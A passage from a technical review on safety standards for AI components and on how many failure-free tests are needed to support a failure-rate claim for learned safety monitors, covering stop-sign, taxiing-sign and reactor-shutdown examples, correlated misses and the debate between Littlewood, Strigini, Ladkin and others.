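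Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 write safety requirements for the AI component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what they should draw on, including the safety requirements already allocated to the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. For a geofence monitor, which checks whether a self-driving car is inside the area it was designed for, this process turns a general hazard into requirements that engineers can act on.

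*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and probabilities for the AI component. The paper argues that these two standards do not provide such a breakdown for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under some conditions and hand control back to the driver under others. A carmaker could therefore follow all three documents and still not know what miss rate its pedestrian detector has to achieve.

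This may change, since ISO registered proposals in February 2026 for new parts, one on definitions and concepts and another on general requirements (ISO/IEC/ITU, *ISO IEC ITU coordination*, 2026).

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The standard sets no pass mark for performance. Developers choose their own safety indicators, justify them to an assessor and track them once the product is in use.

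### Aviation

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI. The committee's main project is a standard (SAE's ARP6983 and EUROCAE's ED-324) for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning.

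The standard is late. The committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that month, still lists it among standards under development. The working group's page at EUROCAE gives June 2027 as the target for supporting information and for a study of what the standard leaves out on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

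The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA expects applicants to quantify how well a model generalises, meaning how much worse it may perform on new data than on the data its developers used. It leaves the acceptable value to each project's safety assessment. DO-178C has no comparable measure for software.

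### European law

Two European Union laws also cover learned safety components. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to check safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. On a plain reading, this requirement may not cover a monitor whose developers froze its weights before selling it, because its behaviour no longer evolves. That would be odd, since a frozen network can be just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning.

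The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. As passed in 2024, the Act applies its duties to these components from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing a delay of up to a year, so the date in force may now be later.

Neither law sets a maximum failure rate. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires the provider's instructions to state the accuracy and the metrics used. A provider could meet the disclosure requirement with an overall accuracy figure, which is a poor measure of missed detections when demands are rare.

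### Should a learned component have a probabilistic target?

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that failures caused by systematic faults should be quantified. Standards already limit how often a whole safety function may fail, and the systematic faults that remain after development contribute to those failures whether or not anyone counts them. Kläs and colleagues think the case is especially strong for learned components, because these are likely to have faults left and good techniques exist for estimating how often the faults will cause failures.

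One example is a network that looks for stop signs in camera images. The target is to miss fewer than 0.2% of images that contain a sign, with 99.99% confidence. Given 100,000 representative and correctly labelled images, the network passes if it misses fewer than 149. A network with a true miss rate of exactly 0.2% would miss about 200, but the limit has to be lower than that to give 99.99% confidence.

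Kläs and colleagues then drop the assumption of ideal conditions. The developers tested the network for German roads, but an owner may drive to France, or the authorities may redesign the sign. If 0.05% of uses fall outside the tested conditions and the network fails in all of them, the miss rate measured in testing has to be below about 0.15%. Labelling errors have a larger effect. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong and every wrong label hides a miss, the number of misses allowed drops from under 149 to under 64, even if every use falls within the tested conditions. With both problems, the measured rate has to be below 0.05%.

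These allowances total 0.15%, and a larger test set does not reduce them. Even if the network recognised every sign in an unlimited number of test images, the developers could not claim a failure probability below 0.0015, which falls in the SIL 2 band for low demand. But a car meets stop signs far too often for the low-demand column to apply. At ten signs an hour, with one image per sign and no backup, 0.0015 per sign would be 0.015 failures an hour, or 1,500 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To do better, the developers would need cleaner labels, tighter control over where people use the network, or other safeguards such as a map of known signs.

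The allowance for use outside the tested conditions is also the least certain part of the calculation. Kläs and colleagues accept that statistics alone usually cannot provide it and that experts have to make a pessimistic estimate. The 99.99% confidence in the final claim therefore depends partly on judgement. This weakens the claim, but leaving the allowance out would mean assuming that such use never happens.

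Developers might stop improving a monitor once it meets its target, so Kläs and colleagues add a second requirement that developers reduce faults as far as is reasonably practicable even then. They also point out that the standard's bands may be too strict for some uses. For example, if people currently accept a small risk without any protection, a warning about it could be worth having even if it often fails to sound.

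Ladkin is more doubtful about learned components. He writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings are hard to analyze. Statistical techniques could in theory be used instead, but he calls them controversial for safety software. He does not call them impractical here, and his harsher verdict on statistical proofs of reliability was about operating systems, not frozen classifiers.

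Ladkin is right about the current edition of IEC 61508, because developers who left out every technique that needs readable code would have little to show an assessor. But a black box can still have a failure rate. Testers estimate a PFD by counting missed demands, and they don't need to know how the monitor reached its answers to do that.

His other main objection is to how TR 5469 describes AI systems. In the wording he quotes, a model stores knowledge and an ordinary algorithm queries it. He shows that this does not fit NASA's experimental F-15, in which a neural network was part of the flight controls and so directly influenced the aircraft's movements. But the published text of TR 5469 instead describes a model and its parameters, which for a neural network are its structure and weights. A learned monitor fits that description well, so the objection mainly affects controllers that keep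 learning in use.

Ladkin would instead judge AI components by qualities such as accuracy and whether people can trace the reasoning behind a decision. He suggests that a controller should be accurate on all inputs within its operating range. He does not settle how to express this in terms of risk, which he calls "the big question." A pedestrian detector cannot be perfectly accurate on all inputs, so someone has to decide how much inaccuracy is tolerable, and that decision sets a probabilistic target.

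Testers can measure a learned component's error rate well only if it fails often enough during testing, and the same is true of ordinary software. A network that misses one sign in 500 will miss about 200 in 100,000 images, enough for a good estimate. One that misses a sign in ten million would most likely miss none, and testers would face the same difficulty as with a well-made conventional program. Measured targets are therefore most practical at the weak end of the SIL table, where the permitted failure rates are highest.

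A stronger reason for such targets is that, without a measured failure rate, assessors have very little evidence that a monitor will act when needed. The development practices for conventional aviation software have a long service record, but those in TR 5469 date from 2024 and have no comparable record.

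## How is a system's safety target turned into a target for the monitor?

Engineers need to know what miss rate the system can tolerate before they can judge whether a measured rate is low enough. Safety targets apply to whole functions, such as warning a pilot of danger, so engineers have to decide how much of the function's permitted failure rate to allot to the monitor, and then work out what this requires of the neural network inside it.

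In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center turns the safety target for an aircraft emergency braking system into a target for the monitor. The paper takes the system and most of its safety assessment from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

### From a failed alert to a missed sign

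The braking system helps pilots while an aircraft taxis. A neural network searches images from a forward-facing camera for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. When it finds one, the system warns the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the warning.

Pilots watch for these signs anyway, so the alert matters mainly when they are distracted. A failed alert therefore counts as "minor", the category for slight reductions in safety margins, and aviation guidance allows one such failure per 1,000 flight hours.

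A fault tree divides this allowance among the possible causes. The failed alert is at the top, and below it are the failures that could cause it, such as a malfunction of the cockpit warning system, a hardware failure or a sign that the detector does not confirm. Any one of these is enough, so the probability of a failed alert is roughly the sum of their probabilities, which must stay within the allowance. As is usual in aviation, the tree leaves out errors in conventional software.

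The allowance for the whole alert is 4 in 1,000 on an average four-hour flight, and the detector may use a tenth of that, or 4 in 10,000, for missed signs. An aircraft meets two "No Entry" signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the detector's share to 2 in 10,000. Pai calls this a limit per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs makes it a limit per sign. The split between causes is a design choice, and engineers with more reliable hardware could give the detector a larger share.

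Pai also corrects the original fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting system. A network can overlook a sign even when the system is fully available.

### Twelve images and a vote

The network doesn't have to meet the limit of 2 in 10,000 on every image, because it processes 12 images of each sign. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for collecting the 12 images.

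Ordinary software then counts the hits and confirms a sign if there are at least six, so the detector misses a sign when seven or more of the 12 images are misses. If q is the chance of a miss on each image, and the misses are independent, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images are the misses. With q at 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. The other terms add about 0.000003. The detector therefore misses about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of what the limit allows. The limit would be reached at a q of about 0.124, and Pai requires 0.1 to leave a margin.

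By this calculation, a network that misses one image in ten gives a detector that misses one sign in 20,000. Lowering the threshold to five hits would allow a miss rate of about 0.17 per image, by the same formula, but would also make false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they ignore them.

The result is very sensitive to q. If q were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the detector would miss about 0.4% of signs, nearly 80 times as many. Testers therefore need a precise estimate of q. Pai asks for one within 0.012 of the true value, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error.

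The size of the test set follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples, the chance that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.001 gives

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²)

which comes to 26,393 samples. The inequality holds for any distribution of the data, so it asks for more samples than necessary. Pai notes that a normal approximation would need fewer, and for a miss rate near 0.1 it gives about 6,800.

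### When one sign defeats every image

The improvement from 0.1 to 0.00005 depends on the misses being independent. But 12 images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same weather and light, through the same lens. If the sign is faded or the lens is dirty, every image has the same defect.

Suppose a sign is either detected in all twelve of its images or missed in all of them. The chance of missing it is then 0.1, the same as with one image, which exceeds the limit of 0.0002.

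Much weaker dependence between misses would also break the limit. Independent misses account for 0.00005, which leaves 0.00015. That remainder is used up if the detector misses 0.015% of signs, or about one in 6,700, in every image. Its miss rate per image would rise only from 10% to 10.01%, too little to reveal the problem. Even if each of the 26,393 test images showed a different sign, only about four of the roughly 2,600 misses would involve these signs.

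The table gives four ways in which a network could have a miss rate of about 0.1 per image.

| Pattern of misses | Share of signs missed | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| Independent, except that 0.015% of signs fail in every image | 0.0002 | Equal |
| 75% of images missed on the 1% of approaches in fog, 9.3% on the rest | 0.0095 | 47 times |
| 10% of signs fail in every image, the rest in none | 0.1 | 500 times |

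The table's fog figures are hypothetical, but real detectors can perform that badly. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a detector on images from road traffic. It found 65% of the people overall but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two cases are too few for a precise rate, but the weakness doesn't show in the overall figure. In the table's fog example, misses are still independent from one image to the next on any given approach. The detector fails because fog raises the miss rate for all 12 images at once.

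Hardware engineers routinely allow for shared failures. Their formula for voting sensors includes a common-cause fraction, the share of failures that affect all the sensors together. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) uses 10% for pressure transmitters in one example. Pai's formula is the same but omits this term. If 10% of the network's misses came from signs that it always misses, the detector would miss at least 1% of signs, 50 times the limit. For the detector to stay within the limit, that share would have to be below about 0.15%.

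### Evidence from real detectors

Software engineers knew about this problem long before neural networks became common in vehicles. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994), in *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, wrote that the independence of successive program runs "is often false". Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that failure-causing inputs tend to lie close together and physical measurements change gradually, so once a system's inputs enter a region of failure-causing inputs, they tend to stay there for a while.

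Voting over several images of the same object can reduce errors much less than it would if the errors were independent. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a network on series of ten images, each series showing one German traffic sign as a car approached it. The network misread 7.89% of the images. Voting over all ten images in a series reduced the error rate to 3.69%, but would have reduced it to below 0.06% if the errors had been independent.

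Part of this dependence came from the test's design. The researchers artificially added rain, darkness, dirt and other defects to the images, and kept most of these defects constant within a series. That seems realistic, since rain and dirt rarely disappear within a second. Misreading a sign also differs from failing to see it. Still, this network made fewer errors per image than Pai allows, yet its error rate after voting was more than 180 times Pai's limit for missed signs.

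Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, assumed, as Pai did, that misses in different frames are independent. They studied a lidar detector that has to see a stopped car, and calculated that a crash would take at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames. The detector missed the car in about 5% of frames. With an allowance for sampling error, the binomial formula gave a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 for 14 or more misses. They accept that the independence assumption is appropriate only for typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame.

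Their remedy is to use a separate calculation for each condition that affects the detector. For example, they treat errors in successive frames as independent in rain, but not when a car's reflective surface causes them. This would deal with the fog in the table if engineers had thought of fog and had enough foggy images. Salay and colleagues had only 67 frames of crowded scenes. The detector did slightly better on these than on ordinary scenes, but with so few frames the upper bound on its miss rate was 11%, compared with 6.7% for ordinary scenes. With these bounds, the binomial formula gave a chance of a dangerous series of misses that was 180 times as high for crowded scenes.

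Assuming that failures are independent can also cause errors while a system is running. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a distant car that a lidar detector lost for three frames, probably because the car's black surface absorbed the laser light. A tracker that treats misses as independent, with a 5% chance each, would lower its probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. A tracker that allows for persistent misses would keep it at about 88%. Across their whole test, allowing for persistent misses raised the tracking score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with the better lidar detector, but that score averages over thousands of observations, so it barely reflects rare failures.

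### Does the assumption matter if it only sets the requirement?

Pai accepts that successive images are not independent and gives two reasons for using the formula anyway. The first is that random misses lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst case, a detector that is always wrong. Pai concludes that requirements based on random misses describe the "tolerable worst-case", so any detector that meets them will also meet the limit.

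A calculation based on random misses does not cover the worst case, because persistent misses are worse. If a detector misses every image of 10% of signs and no images of the rest, it meets the requirement of 0.1 per image but exceeds the limit by a factor of 500.

Pai's better reason is that the formula only sets the requirements, and testers must then check the finished detector on real, correlated images. One requirement is the limit itself, that the detector miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. If testers check this directly on complete approaches, persistent misses will count against the detector, so the independence assumption can do no harm.

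In that case, though, the safety claim rests on the test of complete approaches, and 0.1 per image is only a design goal. A network can fail to meet this goal and still detect every sign. If it always misses the sign in the first three images, when the sign is farthest away, but detects it in the other nine, its miss rate is 0.25 per image.

Pai also limits the share of misses within any set of 12 images to 0.187, which allows at most two misses. This limit would catch cases where the network misses the same sign in every image. But even if misses were independent and occurred at the permitted rate of 0.1, about one approach in nine would have three or more, so a detector that satisfies Pai's formula would repeatedly exceed this limit.

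### Using repetition safely

Repetition can make a weak model much more reliable when its misses come from things that change between images, such as sensor noise or a passing obstruction. It helps much less when the cause lasts for the whole approach. Engineers can make repetition more effective by making the images differ more, for instance by spreading them over a longer time or adding a camera at another angle. In this system, however, every extra second at full taxiing speed uses up another 15 metres.

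A monitor that receives only one input per demand cannot rely on repeated checks, so its miss rate on single inputs has to meet the whole limit. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) derives a failure probability for classifiers that score each input, for use in a system's safety analysis, and demonstrates the method on breast cancer detection.

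When a monitor has several chances to detect a hazard, developers can write the requirement for the whole sequence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, includes such a requirement in addition to its limits for single images. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss each pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. Testers can check this by counting the sequences that meet the limit, without assuming anything about how misses within a sequence depend on each other.

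Pai's limit is much stricter, requiring the detector to find 99.98% of signs. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets it, testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches with no missed signs. If each approach supplied 12 of the 26,393 images in Pai's test set, the set would cover only about 2,200 approaches.

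## How much testing does a failure-rate claim need?

The figure of 15,000 failure-free approaches comes from a rule that applies to any monitor. To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor's PFD is below p, testers need about 3/p independent demands without a failure. Here p was 2 in 10,000, and 3 divided by 0.0002 is 15,000. Depending on the claim, the testing can take anywhere from a few hours of computing to longer than recorded history. Engineers have disagreed since the early 1990s about what to do when a claim needs more testing than is feasible.

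### The rule for failure-free tests

In the Bernoulli model described earlier, a monitor with a PFD of p gets through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers set this equal to α, the chance of a lucky pass that they are willing to accept, as Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) explain in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α

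When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so taking logarithms gives

n ≈ ln(1/α) / p

ln(1/α) is 3.0 for 95% confidence (α = 0.05) and 4.6 for 99% confidence (α = 0.01). Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 50% more tests, while claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

For functions that run continuously, the same rule applies to hours of operation. Claiming a failure rate of λ per hour takes 3/λ failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 4.6/λ at 99%. Ladkin applies both versions of the rule to the SILs.

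| SIL | Claim: PFD below | Failure-free demands, 95% | Failure-free demands, 99% | Claim: failures per hour below | Failure-free hours, 95% | Failure-free hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 46 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million |

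A SIL 3 claim about failures per demand requires 3,000 test demands. For continuous operation, a SIL 4 claim requires 300 million hours of testing, or about 34,000 years on one machine, and even a SIL 1 claim requires 34 years.

These counts correspond to the weak end of each SIL band. Annex D of IEC 61508 uses the strict end, so nearly all its counts are ten times higher. The exception is the SIL 1 entry for hours at 99% confidence in the copy that Daniels and Tudor print. That entry must be a misprint, because it is lower than the entry for 95%.

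A failure probability only has to meet the limit at the weak end of a band to fall within it, but that limit covers hardware and software together. For SIL 2, the limit is 0.01. If the hardware has a PFD of 0.0044, like the valve described earlier, about 0.0056 is left for the software. Showing that the software meets this lower limit takes about 540 failure-free demands instead of 300.

Good monitors often fail a test that allows no failures. A monitor with a PFD of 0.0005, half the claimed limit of 0.001, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a monitor would need a PFD of about 0.000017, nearly 60 times lower than the claimed limit.

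Testers can avoid this by planning a longer test that allows some failures. For 95% confidence, a test takes about 4.7/p demands if it allows one failure and 6.3/p if it allows two. Testers must fix the length in advance, and nobody may change the program during the test. Daniels and Tudor write that testers have to start again after any failure. That is the practice for nuclear protection systems, where developers correct the software after each failure. Mathematically, a restart is necessary only if someone changes the program. For a learned monitor, whose developers expect a few misses, counting the misses makes more sense than retraining and restarting after each one.

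### When testers can afford the count

A reactor's shutdown system may face less than one real demand a year. Collecting 3,000 would take millennia, so testers simulate them. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a PFD of 10⁻³. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, mentions a test of 46,000 demands on the same system. The two accounts differ, but both numbers exceed the 4,600 demands needed for 99% confidence in 10⁻³.

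Sizewell B's designers originally wanted 10⁻⁴. According to Littlewood, the experts who assessed the system agreed that their evidence supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. A review of the whole plant's safety case showed that 10⁻³ was low enough, partly because a simpler hard-wired system backed up the software.

A later American project ran such a test on a system that shuts down a research reactor in Idaho if conditions in one of its experimental loops become dangerous (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017, *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*). The researchers took the possible accident sequences from the reactor's existing risk assessment. A physics simulation then calculated how pressure, temperature and flow would change in each accident, and an automated rig fed those signals to the real control system and recorded whether it ordered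 a shutdown.

In 10,000 test cases, Chu and colleagues found no fault in the system's logic. One apparent failure did not recur, and they traced it to the test equipment. By the rule, 10,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence in a PFD below 0.0003, which is in the SIL 3 band. If the apparent failure had been real, the bound would have been about 0.00047, still in SIL 3.

Software that runs without special hardware is faster to test. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test environment at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core. Supporting a claim that the PFD is at most one in a million, with 99% confidence, takes about 4.6 million failure-free tests. At that speed, one core would run them in about four hours.

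The required number of tests is therefore practical for many monitors that rarely have to act. Monitors that face frequent demands need many more tests, because the hourly limit on dangerous failures is spread over more demands. The screening classifier described earlier receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, or about 42 an hour. To stay below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the limit for SIL 1, it would need a PFD below 2.4 in 10 million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 12.5 million harmful requests without a miss. A computer could process them quickly, but someone would have to collect or write requests that resemble those the classifier will receive, and check that each one is harmful.

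### Life testing at one in a billion

The best-known argument that some failure-rate claims cannot be tested comes from NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight-control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. That is a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times lower than the strict end of SIL 4, or an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures.

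In a life test, engineers run one or more copies of a system under realistic conditions and record when they fail. Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would run, on average, before the first failure.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies. A test that stops at the first failure also gives weak evidence. If engineers set the pass mark so that 95% of systems meeting the target pass, about 60% of systems ten times worse will also pass. Waiting for three failures cuts that share to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies, or 3 × 10¹⁰ hours in total. The failure-free rule requires the same total for 95% confidence.

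Developers might hope to shorten the test by using the failures they find while debugging. They run a program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again. A reliability growth model then extrapolates the trend to predict the latest version's failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. A straight line fitted the logarithms of its failure probabilities fairly well, with each fix removing about three quarters of the remaining failure probability.

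The system takes ten inputs a second, so it processes 360,000 on a 10-hour flight and must fail on no more than 2.8 inputs in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the straight line holds over another eleven orders of magnitude, and there is no evidence that it does.

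Butler and Finelli concede that a system can escape the limit if its inputs arrive slowly and testers can run them quickly. The expected time to the first failure is

D = R · K · t / P

where R is the time to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in service, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the permitted probability of failure. They kept the one-in-a-billion target and a test time of 0.1 seconds per input, and varied only how often inputs arrive.

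| Inputs in service | Expected time to the first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A failure-free test that gives 95% confidence takes three times as long, which for monthly inputs is still only seven weeks. Butler and Finelli set such cases aside because their paper is about "real-time" systems, and slow systems are not usually real-time. They also warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input and that checking the answers takes time too.

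But this exception is important for safety monitors. A monitor that resets after each demand and faces one a month fits the bottom row of the table, provided that testers can simulate a demand in a fraction of a second. The paper's figures apply to systems that must be right ten times a second for hours, although its title suggests a general impossibility. Butler and Finelli also rejected redundant versions of a program as a way around the limit, because nobody could test whether the versions fail independently at these failure rates.

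### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a Bayesian route. A Bayesian assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate λ and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose the assessor begins by treating every value of λ as equally plausible and then sees the program run for t₀ hours without a failure. The updated belief has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), so high failure rates have become unlikely. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this belief gives

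P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 99% chance of running another 10 hours without failure, a 50% chance of running another 1,000 and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. The chance of it running without failure for as long again as it was tested is 50%, however long the test. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore has to observe a billion failure-free hours first.

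Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, so they also tried others. They asked what an assessor would have to believe before a test of only 1,000 hours to conclude afterwards that a program had an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one example, the assessor had to put that chance at 46% before the test, which raised it to 50%. Nearly all the confidence therefore came from the prior belief, which would itself need evidence.

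They also examined debugging records. In the test of a command and control system, developers fixed a fault after every failure, and a growth model estimated the average time to the next failure.

| Failures so far | Total test time (seconds) | Estimated time to next failure (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896 | 63 |

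The program kept improving, but each improvement took longer. Between the 40th failure and the 120th, total test time grew almost ninefold, while the estimated time to the next failure only tripled. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain are harder to find and fixing them helps less. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen the same pattern in their work.

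Growth models have another weakness, even for modest targets. They extrapolate from earlier fixes, but the latest fix may have introduced a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm that could do. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the program as new after each fix and count only the failure-free demands since then. The same applies to a learned monitor after each retraining.

Littlewood and Strigini considered a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour meaningful. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it means about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure from the system concerned, which is a reasonable requirement when each aircraft has many such systems. They advised avoiding designs that depend so heavily on software. British nuclear guidelines of the time did this by not allowing an assumed probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.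 Showing a PFD of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence takes 46,000 failure-free demands, which is well within reach of automated testing.

### What engineers concluded from the limit

In a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini found that engineers had drawn opposite lessons from these results. Those who rejected putting numbers on design faults altogether were also unhappy with existing certification. They wanted better development practices, but without any estimate of how much those practices reduce failures.

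Others used the infeasibility argument to defend certification by process. Since nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, they reasoned, the aviation standard DO-178B was right not to require such a demonstration. Daniels and Tudor argue similarly, citing both 1993 papers and the service record of aviation software. They also propose an approach that they say provides evidence of safety before software enters service.

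Even if testing cannot show that a program meets 10⁻⁹, it does not follow that good development practices can. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) point out in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that an appeal to 30 years of good service is itself a statistical argument, though an informal one. To complete it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of the systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that they did so because they followed the standard.

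Even if each of the 27,000 jets now in service flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would take about 37 years to log the 3 billion failure-free hours that 95% confidence requires. Those hours would also be split among the many different programs the aircraft run. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the next program. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for this: after n successes in n projects, an assessor with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful projects, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh misses its target.

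Littlewood and Strigini want assessors to keep using probabilities and to state how confident they are in each claim. An assessor might report very little confidence that a flight-control system meets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The two consider this a benefit, because whoever approves the system must then decide openly whether to accept the risk, set a weaker target at first or keep the system out of service. This seems the most honest position, although it gives regulators no rule for how much confidence is enough.

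Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up test time across copies. They argue that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that one copy will run for two hours. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that testing many copies is equivalent to testing one copy repeatedly if the unit is a trial, which begins in a fixed starting state and ends in success or failure. Each argument is right for a different kind of software. A program that slowly fills its memory may fail only after days, and short runs would never reveal the problem. A shutdown device that resets after every demand carries nothing over to the next, so it doesn't matter whether testers put a million demands to one copy or one demand to each of a million copies.

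Ladkin also describes a problem with refusing statistical evidence. A colleague's company makes sensors for chemical plants, and the sensors' software has not caused a failure in decades. The software predates IEC 61508, so strict compliance would mean replacing it with new software that has no record. Ladkin overstates the problem, because the standard does allow a "proven in use" argument. But that argument still requires a statistical judgment about whether the record is long enough.

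### Why there is no fixed limit

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper related the length of a failure-free test to the failure-rate claim it supports, and left readers to judge how much testing they could pay for. Many engineers cite the pair as having shown that nobody can claim a PFD better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for software, but in 2011 the two replied that they had never proposed any such figure. They wrote that it "would be absurd" to claim the same limits for all software-based safety systems, which range from a few lines of code in a reactor to air traffic control networks.

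Faster computers let testers simulate far more demands than they could in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini think other doubts now matter more than the number of tests. One is whether the test harness, the equipment that feeds in inputs and records outputs, reproduces real conditions. Another is whether the oracle, the means of deciding if each output was right, can be trusted.

More testing does not remove these doubts. Suppose an assessor assigns a 2% chance that the oracle cannot detect the failures that matter. A million passes would leave that chance at 2% or more, because a faulty oracle would report them too. Without other evidence, confidence in the claim cannot rise much above 98%. In the Idaho test, the engineers noticed and investigated a false failure produced by the equipment, but they would have had nothing to investigate if the equipment had hidden a real one.

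Oracles are harder to build for some tasks than for others. For a simulated reactor accident, the right answer is always to shut down. Ashmore's oracle was an executable specification, and it used most of the computing time. The software could process about a million cases a second on each core alone, but only 320 with the oracle. For a learned monitor, the oracle is usually a set of human-assigned labels, and getting even 0.1% of them wrong can use up most of a tight allowance, as the stop-sign example showed.

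### The case for measuring where possible

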